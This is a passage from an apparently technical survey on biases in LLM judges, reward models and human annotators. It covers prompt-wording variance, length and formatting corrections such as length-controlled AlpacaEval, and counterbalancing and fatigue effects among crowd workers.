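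In a comparison of four judges, variation between repeated calls accounted for most of the disagreement in Qwen3.6 (76%) and GPT-OSS (88.5%), while the order of the answers was the largest source for Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Wording was not the largest source for any of the four, so for these judges an order swap or a few repeats would be a better first use of extra calls than paraphrasing.

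### Rewording or repeating at equal cost

Let W be the variance between wordings and C the variance between repeated calls with the same wording. For n calls, the variance of the mean is

W + C/n with one wording repeated n times, and

(W + C)/n with n wordings used once each.

With five calls, W = 1 and C = 1, repeats give 1.2 and rewordings give 0.4. If C is 8, repeats give 2.6 and rewordings give 1.8. The rewording figure is lower by 0.8 both times, but the relative advantage is much smaller when the judge is noisy.

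The formulas assume that the original wording is a random draw from the same set as the others. A carefully tuned prompt may be better than its paraphrases, in which case the ensemble adds worse wordings. Kozodoi and colleagues found that paraphrases had a small advantage over repeats when models answered benchmark questions. Neither *Prompt Lottery* nor *JudgeSense* compares the two for judges.

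Yagubyan had two judges compare answers to 10 questions under two equivalent prompts, running each prompt 20 times. The majority verdict over those 20 runs changed with the prompt in 25% of cases, so repeating a single prompt may not remove the effect of its wording. However, that is only about five of 20 cases, and some of the changes could be noise, since the pairs of answers were closely matched.

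Repeating a prompt is also more convenient than rewording it, because a single call can return several completions of the same prompt, while each new wording needs its own call. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) gets eight scores for each answer from one call.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Language models seem less sensitive to wording when researchers score their answers more flexibly. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer questions from six benchmarks under 12 wordings. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, they scored Gemma 2 by the probability it gave to each answer option. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model instead compared Gemma 2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell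 to 0.5 points. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

The researchers reworded the questions the models answered but kept the judge's own instructions the same for each benchmark. Their result therefore shows that a judge with an answer key can recognize a correct answer in different words. It doesn't show how the judge would react if its own prompt were reworded, which *Prompt Lottery* and *JudgeSense* measure. Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. When people checked a sample of answers, only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 wordings.

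Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, changed the judge's instructions and concluded that the effect was small. When they removed the list of valid scores from a prompt for grading summaries, about 30% of scores moved by one point. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, they counted 439 of 495 cases as consistent because both scores matched the human score or neither did. A change from 2 to 3 therefore counts as consistent if the human score is 5. The result suggests that accuracy changed less than the scores themselves, but it gives little information about how far the wrong scores moved.

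### Rewording the answer

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested reward models on altered versions of RewardBench, a benchmark where the model should give the better of two answers a higher score. They used 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases, typos, translation into Spanish and back, extra quotation marks, and misleading comments in code. They usually applied the same change to both answers, so the ranking should stay the same even if a change such as extra quotation marks makes each answer look worse.

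All ten models tested became less accurate, and some changes pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, the better answer always put the result in a box, while the worse one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that the model had partly been scoring the format. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one that did best on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

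Paraphrases are riskier than changes of format. One question in the benchmark asks for two ocean animals. The better answer names two, and the worse one names three. A paraphraser that shortened the worse answer to two animals would remove its mistake. Wu and colleagues checked some of their paraphrases by hand, but they don't guarantee that all of them keep the meaning. Paraphrasing also replaces the writer's style with the paraphraser's, so when style is part of what the judge should assess, averaging over paraphrases removes real differences in quality.

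Instead of averaging over paraphrases at every use, a developer can train the reward model to score them alike. Let R(x, y) be the model's score for answer y to prompt x, let s be the human score, and let y′ be a paraphrase of y. Wu and colleagues minimized the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))².

The first term keeps the score close to the human one, and the second penalizes any difference between the two versions' scores. They set α to 10 in most experiments. For comparison, they also trained a model that treated each paraphrase as another example with the same human score. Its loss is (R(x, y) − s)² + (R(x, y′) − s)². If m is the average error on the two versions and d is the difference between their scores, this equals 2m² + ½d², so it also penalizes the difference, but much less heavily.

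| RewardBench category | Standard: original → altered | Paraphrases as extra examples: original → altered | Consistency training: original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

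Consistency training gave the highest accuracy on altered text in every category except safety, but the lowest on the original text in all four. On difficult chat, it reduced the gap between the two accuracies from about 17 points to 9. Over half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original text, and the rest from a 3.6-point rise on altered text. Some of the lost accuracy may have depended on features such as the answer format, in which case losing it does no harm.

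The training also helped with changes it hadn't included, such as typing errors and added text, but it helped less with paraphrases themselves. The drop in accuracy under paraphrasing shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points on ordinary chat, but hardly changed on difficult chat and grew slightly on reasoning.

When Wu and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, or to choose examples for further training, the consistency-trained version led to better answers than the standard one, winning up to 59% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B judged these comparisons and had also written the training paraphrases, so its preferences may have contributed to the result. The second term of the formula is zero when a reward model overrates an answer and its paraphrase by the same amount, so the penalty does not discourage that error.

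### Who writes the rewordings

Because nobody can list every possible wording, the average depends on who writes the rewordings. Suppose a judge passes 80% of responses when the criterion is "understandable" and 60% when it is "clear and easy to comprehend". If one writer uses the stricter phrase in four of five prompts, the average pass rate is 64%. If another uses it in only one of five, the average is 76%. Both sets of wordings are reasonable, and neither average is correct by definition.

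This example is plausible because *Prompt Lottery* suggests that "clear and easy" may imply a higher standard. Claude 3 Opus wrote all four alternatives in that experiment, so any phrase it tends to use could affect every result. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe their templates as "a fixed set, not a sample", and so limit their results to those wordings.

A language model that checks the paraphrases may miss the same differences as the model that wrote them. Using several writers, including people, and a checker from outside the group reduces this risk. Comparing the judge's averages on two independently written sets of paraphrases tests for this problem. If the averages differ by more than the variation within each set would predict, the choice of writer matters, and adding more paraphrases from either writer won't remove the difference.

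For pairs of answers, the evaluator should also run each wording in both orders, as Feng and colleagues did, because the strength of position bias can change with the wording. If answer A came first under three wordings and second under two, the average would mix the effect of wording with the effect of position.

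## Correcting for length

Swapping the order of two answers leaves both unchanged, but shortening an answer may make it worse. The closest equivalent of an order swap is to make the weaker answer the longer one. *JudgmentBench* (2026) did this with human judges. In its original pairs, the longer output was the better one 99.3% of the time, so a preference for length was hard to distinguish from a preference for quality. The researchers then generated new outputs to make the weaker one longer, and showed them to people who had judged the original pairs. The better output's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

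The average of these two figures is 57.0%, so 7.0 points of the original 20.3-point lead over an even split remain after the reversal, and the other 13.3 points depend on length. If those 13.3 points had depended on order instead, an evaluator could discard them as bias. *JudgmentBench* warns against doing so for length, because the longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, and generating text to a target length may change its quality in other ways. A length correction therefore requires a statistical or causal assumption about how much of the advantage is undeserved.

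### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with a fixed set of baseline answers, which it also wrote, and gives a probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The benchmark randomizes the order of the answers but originally did not correct for length. When GPT-4 Turbo itself was tested, telling it to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

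Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b on question x) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the general difference between model m and baseline b. In the second, ΔL is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The third term allows for questions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues correct the win rate by setting the length term to zero on every question and averaging the resulting probabilities.

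The correction is designed to produce a figure that behaves like an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, because all three terms are then zero. The win rates of m over b and b over m always add up to 100% (60% and 40%, for example), because swapping the models reverses the sign of every term and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z).

In this invented example, a model has θ_m − θ_b = −0.4 and φ = 1.2, and s is 200 words. For simplicity, the benchmark has three questions and the regression reproduces the judge's probabilities exactly.

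| Question | Extra words | Length term | Question term | Raw win probability | Corrected win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +300 | +1.09 | +0.5 | 0.766 | 0.525 |
| 2 | +200 | +0.91 | 0 | 0.626 | 0.401 |
| 3 | −100 | −0.55 | −0.5 | 0.189 | 0.289 |
| Mean | | | | 0.527 | 0.405 |

Correcting for length lowers the model's raw win rate from 52.7% to 40.5%, so the model now loses to the baseline. The correction raises its chance of winning on the third question, where its answer was shorter.

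On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range across the three instructions from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase is weaker evidence than it looks because its p-value was 0.07 and Arena voters may also like long answers.

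Dubois and colleagues fit φ separately for each model, so its estimate depends on whether the model wins more often on questions where its answer is longer than usual. If the model's answers are longer by nearly the same amount every time, the data can't separate φ from θ, just as a leaderboard that always shows the reference first can't separate the slot effect from the reference's score. The researchers added a weak penalty on φ, mainly to discourage gaming with truncated answers. In this case, the penalty shifts more of the credit for the lead to the model.

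Evaluators still use the method. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version of it, without the question term, to compare chatbots tailored to individual users.

### Dividing by length and matching lengths

A simpler correction is to divide the win rate by a function of length. Dubois and colleagues tried several such functions. They also tried averaging the win rate on questions where the model's answer was longer with the win rate on questions where it was shorter. The last column below shows how much the win rate varies when the model is told to be concise or detailed.

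| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation with instructed length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% |
| Division by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% |
| Average of longer and shorter cases | 0.95 | 15% |

Dividing each model's win rate by its relative length did nearly as well as regression, but the results are generally no longer win rates. If two models are tied at 50% and one writes 1.5 times as much, that model gets 33% and the other gets 75%, which add up to 108%.

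*SERL* (2025), a method in which a model learns from comparisons of its own answers, combines division with a form of matching. It discards comparisons between answers of very different lengths and multiplies each remaining win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A 90-word answer that beats a 100-word answer is credited with 1.11 wins, and a 110-word answer that beats the same answer is credited with 0.91.

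*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) matches answer lengths before judging. For its benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each question, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same range. Human raters also judged three kinds of GPT-4 answer under both the original and the matched design.

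| Instruction to GPT-4 | Original references: people | Original references: judge | Original references: judge, length-controlled | Matched references: people | Matched references: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

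Hu and colleagues point out that the length-controlled rates differ from the human ratings in the first column by an average of 16 points, compared with 4 for the raw rates. But those raters saw answers of different lengths, while the length-controlled rate estimates what the rate would be at equal length. Human ratings of the matched pairs are therefore a fairer standard. The length-controlled rates differ from those ratings by an average of just under 6 points, and the matched judge differs by about 1.

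The last row raises the most doubt about the regression. The regression shows no benefit from the third instruction, but people preferred the resulting answers 59% of the time even against references of similar length. It seems to have treated a real improvement as an effect of length. The 59% may be too high, though, because GPT-4 had to write the matched references to a word count, which may have made them worse.

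Matching can also show how much of an improvement depends on length. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training lengthened the largest model's answers from 184 to 267 words and raised its win rate against the original references by 8.3 points. Against matched references, the gain was 7.0 points, so most of it did not depend on the added length.

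### Removing length from a reward model

The methods above correct a benchmark result. A developer who uses a reward model for training needs a corrected score for every answer, and the simplest option is to subtract a fixed amount per token (a word or part of a word). *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares such a penalty, one point per 1,000 tokens, with a method that changes the reward model itself. A small classifier learns to predict which of two answers is longer from the reward model's internal representations. The reward model learns to predict human preferences while making the longer answer harder for the classifier to identify. Unlike a penalty on the correlation between length and reward, this method can also remove nonlinear effects of length.

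The correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. The ideal correlation may not be zero, because longer answers may be better on average. A policy trained with the new reward model averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for a widely used uncorrected reward model and 61.4% for the fixed penalty. Its answers to difficult chat questions averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline.

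In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) corrected a finished reward model without retraining it. They started with school math problems, where a longer answer can still be correct, and collected three answers to each: a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer more than twice as long. The correction has three steps.

1. Record the reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers h, for each concise and each long correct answer.
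2. Subtract the average state for concise answers from the average for long ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents length.
3. When scoring a new answer, replace h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the part of the state that lies along p.

This is another orthogonal projection, but it removes one direction inside the model instead of averaging over equivalent forms. It assumes that p contains length and little else.

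The researchers tested five reward models. The oldest favored long answers. The developers of several newer ones had tried to prevent this, and those models had the opposite bias. They were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was long. The projection reduced both errors. On a broad set of answers, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 in the oldest model. It rose from 0.27 to 0.31 in one of the newer ones, as expected when a penalty on length is reduced. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

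Fein and colleagues have a clear standard for their test problems, that length alone should never make a wrong answer beat a correct one, but essays and advice have no such standard. In the best-of-64 test, the researchers built a new direction for open-ended questions from similar questions instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

### When length carries quality

Hu and colleagues divide the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that a judge accepts the answer, and depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict from the question. Desirability doesn't depend on length, but information mass usually grows with it.

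One test used GPT-4's answer pasted three times in a row. This tripled the length without adding information, and the repeated answer lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Length alone was therefore not enough to win. The tests don't fully match the definitions, because repetition also makes an answer look defective, and a text can be hard to predict without being useful.

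If some of the effect of length comes from useful information, the regression removes too much. In the invented example, suppose that 0.5 of the coefficient of 1.2 comes from padding and 0.7 comes from content that the reader wanted. Removing only the padding effect gives a win rate of 47.9%, so the full correction's 40.5% is more than 7 points too low. The judge's verdicts and the answer lengths would be the same however the 1.2 was divided, so finding the right split requires other evidence.

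Human scores can provide some of that evidence. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and conciseness, and had nine language models rate the same answers. The models gave higher scores to longer answers, but this link effectively disappeared once the researchers added the human scores to the regression. The models had mostly been rewarding whatever people also rewarded in longer answers. People may be biased toward length themselves, so this suggests only that the models had little length bias beyond what people have.

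*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reached a similar result by comparing the models that wrote the answers. When six judges graded answers against a list of criteria, longer answers to the same question scored higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. These longer answers also covered more of the criteria. But one model's three sets of answers averaged about 230 characters and had a mean score of 0.875, while another's three sets averaged about 520 characters and had a mean score of 0.868. The wordier model did not gain from its style, so a length correction based on the correlation within questions would have penalized completeness.

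Asking a model to write more doesn't isolate length either. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had two models give concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. The median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and scores rose with length for both models. The researchers used the slope of this relationship to adjust the scores of ten models. They caution that the slope combines the effects of length and content, since a model told to be detailed also adds findings and explanations.

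### How strong the bias is in recent judges

Norman and colleagues studied 21 judges and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge on MT-Bench. They conclude that length bias has become much smaller, but only for the one set of instructions they used. A correlation this close to zero is hard to interpret. If better answers tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation. A penalty for length could cancel it out, but is unlikely to do so almost exactly in all 21 judges.

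A more controlled test found larger effects. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should declare a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer | Preference for markdown |
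|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama 3.3 70B has the strongest length preference here, although its correlation in Norman and colleagues' study was only 0.001. A judge with a near-zero correlation on ordinary answers may therefore still favor padded ones. When Soumik cut answers short instead, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to prefer concise answers when the extra text added nothing, but it still preferred complete answers to truncated ones, so a fixed penalty for length would make its judgments worse.

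Padding could also lower an answer's chances, because a judge may find it long-winded. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore padded either the worse of two answers, which can mislead a judge that rewards padding, or the better one, which can mislead a judge that dislikes it. It is debatable whether marking down a padded answer is a bias, because both answers were correct and complete. The better one was only clearer and more coherent, and padding could easily destroy that advantage.

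### Formatting and style

The last column of Soumik's results compares the same content with and without markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown version. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Correcting for length would not remove this preference when both versions are about equally long.

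Dubois and colleagues note that the same regression can handle other biases as additional features. With formatting included, the part of the formula to be set to zero becomes

φ₁ · tanh(ΔL/s) + φ₂ · ΔH + φ₃ · ΔB + φ₄ · ΔI,

where ΔH, ΔB and ΔI are the differences in the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. The result estimates the win rate if both answers had the same length and formatting. Each feature must change sign when the models are swapped, which keeps the two win rates complementary. The evaluator can reuse the existing verdicts. Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, does this for length by adding it to its Bradley-Terry regression, as *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes.

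Reward models can be corrected in a similar way. Li, Cheng and colleagues trained one on data that included a small number of pairs falsely labeled in favor of bold text or lists. It preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With their method, these figures fell to 51% and 52%. Accuracy rose in three of four categories on a standard test and fell in the fourth, from 98.3% to 93.0%.

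The regression can misattribute the effect of any feature left out of it. Suppose two models are equally good and write equally long answers, but one always uses headings and the other never does, and headings add 1 to the log-odds. A correction for length alone leaves the first model with a win rate of 73% and counts the effect of its headings as quality. If the model instead uses headings mainly in its longer answers, φ absorbs part of their effect, and the correction for length removes that part too. Adding a feature for headings solves the second case, but it can't solve the first with data from these two models alone, because the difference in headings never varies. The evaluator then has to estimate the effect from other models and assume it is the same for all of them.

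A length correction also removes part of the credit for unmeasured merits that are more common in longer answers, such as useful examples. If those examples appear in lists, a correction for list items may remove more. Correcting for more features therefore makes it harder for a model to win through style, but increases the risk of penalizing good answers whose content tends to occur with that style.

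## Counterbalancing crowd workers

Unlike a language model queried in separate conversations, a crowd worker who sees the same two answers in swapped order a minute later will probably recognize them. The worker may then repeat the earlier choice without rereading either answer, and so appear free of position bias even if the order influenced that first choice.

Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, tested how well people remember their own answers. They asked online survey respondents to reproduce an answer given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier. About 60% could do so, and an estimated 17% relied on memory. A one-minute grammar task, designed to interfere with memory, made no difference. People also like to be consistent, so a worker who remembers a verdict has a reason to stick to it.

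Evaluators therefore usually balance the order across workers. Half see answer A first, half see B first, and nobody judges the same pair twice. The workers' position effects cancel in the average but remain in full in each verdict, as they do when each pair is shown in one random order.

Balancing the orders matters when only a few workers judge each pair. Suppose A and B are equally good and every worker picks the first answer with probability 0.6. If three workers vote and two see A first, A wins the majority 55% of the time. An even number of workers, split equally between the orders, removes this advantage. With an odd number, the evaluator can alternate which answer more workers see first. This corrects the total over many pairs, but not the verdict on any single pair.

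A balanced average also hides individual biases. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people comparing two chatbot answers in random positions chose the second almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The human figure would be the same if half the people always chose the first answer and half always chose the second. Repeating some pairs in the other order gives more information. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated 10% of its pairs this way and found people more than 90% consistent. But memory can raise this figure if the same worker sees the repeat, and ordinary disagreement about quality can lower it if a different worker does.

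If the order of responses isn't randomized, even the average is hard to interpret. The paid annotators of *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favored the second response by 5.1%. They may have had a position bias, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

### The green results page

Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, studied the workers who label results for Microsoft's search engine Bing. In one test, 1,000 untrained workers compared two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a white background and the other a neon green one that made the text hard to read. Each worker saw the pages in only one left-right order. The green page won 32% of the votes when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right.

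The balanced figure is 26.5%, but it is doubtful that a quarter of the workers preferred the green page. Suppose that some workers always click left, some always click right, and the rest choose the page they like. The 11-point gap means that the first group is larger than the second by 11% of all workers, but it doesn't determine the size of either group. The results would be the same if 21% liked green, 11% always clicked left and nobody always clicked right, or if nobody liked green, 32% always clicked left and 21% always clicked right.

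Balancing the sides removes the left side's advantage, but careless votes still pull the result toward 50%, which makes the worse page look better than it is. To find out how many workers are careless, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as questions with known answers. Bing's labeling platform uses such questions to block unreliable workers.

Experienced judges showed a much smaller effect. Thomas and colleagues collected over 50,000 judgments on about 5,000 pairs of results pages, showing each pair five times in each arrangement. Pages on the left gained about 2%. This seems to be a relative figure, because the reported test statistic fits a split of roughly 50.5% to 49.5%. An effect this small hardly matters when one page is clearly better, but it can matter when a developer tests a small change to a search engine.

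### Time, fatigue and earlier judgments

Bing's judges also rate single web pages from "bad" to "perfect", and Thomas and colleagues convert these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The scores depend on when the judge works and what the judge has already seen. The table shows which part of each effect can cancel out when two search engines are compared, and what the researchers recommend.

| Effect | Size | What balancing or randomizing cancels | Recommendation |
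|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the screen | 2% to 51%, relative | The average advantage of one side | Show each system equally often on each side |
| Hour of the day | −3.79 to +2.71 points | The shift, if judges score both systems over the same hours | Release all systems' jobs together; repeat some documents in later batches |
| Day of the week | −1.02 to +1.22 points | The shift, if each region scores both systems on the same days | As for the hour |
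| Time in the session | +1.09 points per hour | The rise in scores, but not their narrowing range | Consider capping the labels per session or day |
| First label given | Fades after about ten labels | The average effect on each system | Mix queries within a session |
| Repeated exposure to a site | +0.5 points per exposure | Only the part that both systems share | Measure and report it |
| Strictness of the judge | 13 to 15 points between the quartiles | The difference in strictness, if each judge scores both systems equally often | Measure it and consider normalizing |

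Judges who worked between 2 and 6 a.m. gave the lowest scores. Versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so scoring the old version at night and the new one at lunchtime could create a false improvement. If judges score documents from both versions in random order over the same hours, the time-of-day effect cancels in the comparison, although the absolute scores still change. In April 2021, one of Bing's daily metrics, which usually varied by about 0.1 points, dropped by almost 1.5. The drop coincided with a religious festival in several of the judges' countries, and it disappeared when judges labeled a further set of documents.

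*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows the same distinction on a small scale. Two annotators marked phrases they found annoying, and one of them marked 5.6% of recent examples in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on another day. Because the examples came in random order, this drift raised the rate for all groups of papers alike, so comparisons between groups are safer than the rates themselves. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found a larger association with time. Agreement (kappa) was 33 points lower on tweets that annotators labeled more than a day apart than on tweets they labeled within a minute of each other. However, the later batches coincided with university deadlines, so time may not be the cause.

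Randomizing the order removes only part of the effect of fatigue. As a session went on, Bing's judges worked faster, gave higher scores and varied their scores less. Random order spreads the higher scores evenly over both systems. But if tired judges give good and bad pages similar scores, the measured difference between the systems shrinks in any order, and the evaluator may miss a real improvement.

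The first label in a session also influenced the next few. After a first label of "perfect", later labels of "perfect" were 47% more common than usual. Lenient judges, who would give high labels throughout, may explain some of this but not all of it, because the chance of matching the first label fell steadily until some time after the tenth. Earlier items can also push later scores in the opposite direction. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective ones. In 2024, Beck and colleagues reported order effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language.

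The Estonian researchers showed each annotator the texts in a separate random order. This way, the same texts don't benefit from their position every time, but the influence of earlier texts shows up as disagreement between annotators. More annotators per text would average this out. If everyone saw the same order, they might agree more but share the same error.

The effect of repeated exposure to a site is harder to cancel because the systems being compared may differ in how often they return pages from the same site. Judges scored pages from a site about 2 points higher the fifth time they saw the site than the first. A search engine that often returns pages from a few large sites therefore gains more than one that returns pages from many small sites, even when the pages are shown in random order. Spreading each site's pages across more judges would shrink this advantage, because each judge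 would see the site fewer times.

### Why balancing one factor at a time can fail

In Bing's data, the effect of fatigue depends on the time of day. Thomas and colleagues found that scores rose most steeply during sessions at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., when the effect was 23 times the baseline. At 10 p.m. it was −16 times the baseline, so scores fell during the session. The baseline must be small, since 23 times the overall average of 1.09 points an hour would be 25 points an hour, but the change of direction matters more than the exact multiples.

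In this invented example, systems A and B are equally good, but working late in a session raises scores by 2 points during the day and lowers them by 2 points at night. Each system gets half its labels during the day and half at night, and half early and half late in a session.

| System | Labels by day | Labels at night | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All late in the session: +2 | All early in the session: 0 | +1 |
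| B | All early in the session: 0 | All late in the session: −2 | −1 |

Each factor is balanced, but A still appears 2 points better. To remove the difference, the evaluator has to give both systems the same mix of all four combinations of hour and session stage. This quickly becomes impractical with more factors. Seven days, 24 hours and about 20 combinations of language and region already produce about 3,360 cells.

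Randomly assigning each document to a judge and a time balances every combination on average, including those the evaluator has not thought of, without the need to list the cells. Chance differences remain in small samples. The randomization must cover the whole period, because shuffling documents within a batch does not help if one system's documents all arrive in an earlier batch.

*A multi-mechanism partial counterbalancing approach for multi-session esports performance research* had 170 participants complete 18 conditions over 18 weeks. It used several layers of balancing because fatigue acts within a session and practice acts across sessions, and a Latin square for condition order would have left some of these effects uncontrolled.

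### When the two orders affect people differently

Balancing can also fail because of carryover when workers do two tasks or use two sets of instructions in turn. *Carryover Effects (2 of 4)* gives an example in which doing a condition second adds 2 points, whichever condition it is. The middle column below uses its figures, and the last column changes one of them. Suppose condition 1 gives workers detailed guidelines and condition 2 brief ones. Workers who have read the detailed guidelines keep using them, so they do just as well with the brief ones.

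| | Equal carry-over | Unequal carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 1, done first | 8 | 8 |
| Condition 2, done first | 5 | 5 |
| Condition 1, done second | 10 | 10 |
| Condition 2, done second | 7 | 10 |
| Average advantage of condition 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

Both designs are perfectly balanced, but the second halves the real advantage of the detailed guidelines. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, show formally when the balanced average is correct. Let τ be the true advantage of condition 1, c₁ the amount condition 1 gains from following condition 2, and c₂ the amount condition 2 gains from following condition 1. The first sessions give a difference of τ and the second sessions give τ + c₁ − c₂. With equal weights, the average is

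τ + (c₁ − c₂)/2.

In the last column, this is 3 + (2 − 5)/2 = 1.5.

Poulton and Freeman warned psychologists about this problem, known as asymmetrical transfer, in 1966. According to *Can Adults Accurately Judge Child Weight Status?*, it often arises when people develop a strategy in one condition and keep using it in another where it does not fit. That study avoided it by using a separate group of participants for each condition.

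The order of two questions can matter a lot when annotators label hate speech. Beck and colleagues (2022) asked annotators whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language, and *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports the results.

| Arrangement | Labeled as hate speech | Labeled as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech question first | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Offensive language question first | 39.3% | 33.8% |
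| Average of the two orders | 43.0% | 34.6% |
| Both questions on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% |

Asking about hate speech second lowered its rate by 7.3 points, while asking about offensive language second raised its rate by 1.6 points. The two rates differ by 12.8 points if we count only the question each annotator answered first, by about 8 points in the balanced average, and by 1.3 points when both questions are on one screen. Balancing avoids favoring either order, but it doesn't show which arrangement best measures what people think of the tweets.

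Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, found a case where only one order reduced accuracy. Workers judged whether a document was relevant to a topic. Some first saw only its age, its length and a meaningless random number, gave a verdict, and could revise it after seeing the text. Their final verdicts matched expert labels 67% of the time, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. Workers who saw the text first and the other details afterward were as accurate as those who saw everything at once. Using both orders equally would average about 74%, so dropping the harmful order would work better than balancing the two.

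### Designs that avoid carry-over

The simplest remedy is to use only the first condition each worker sees. Ho and Min point out that researchers often test people in several conditions because participants are scarce or expensive. Crowd workers are usually plentiful, so researchers can often afford a separate group for each condition. Separate groups require more workers, though, because differences in strictness between workers no longer cancel out as they do when each worker judges every condition.

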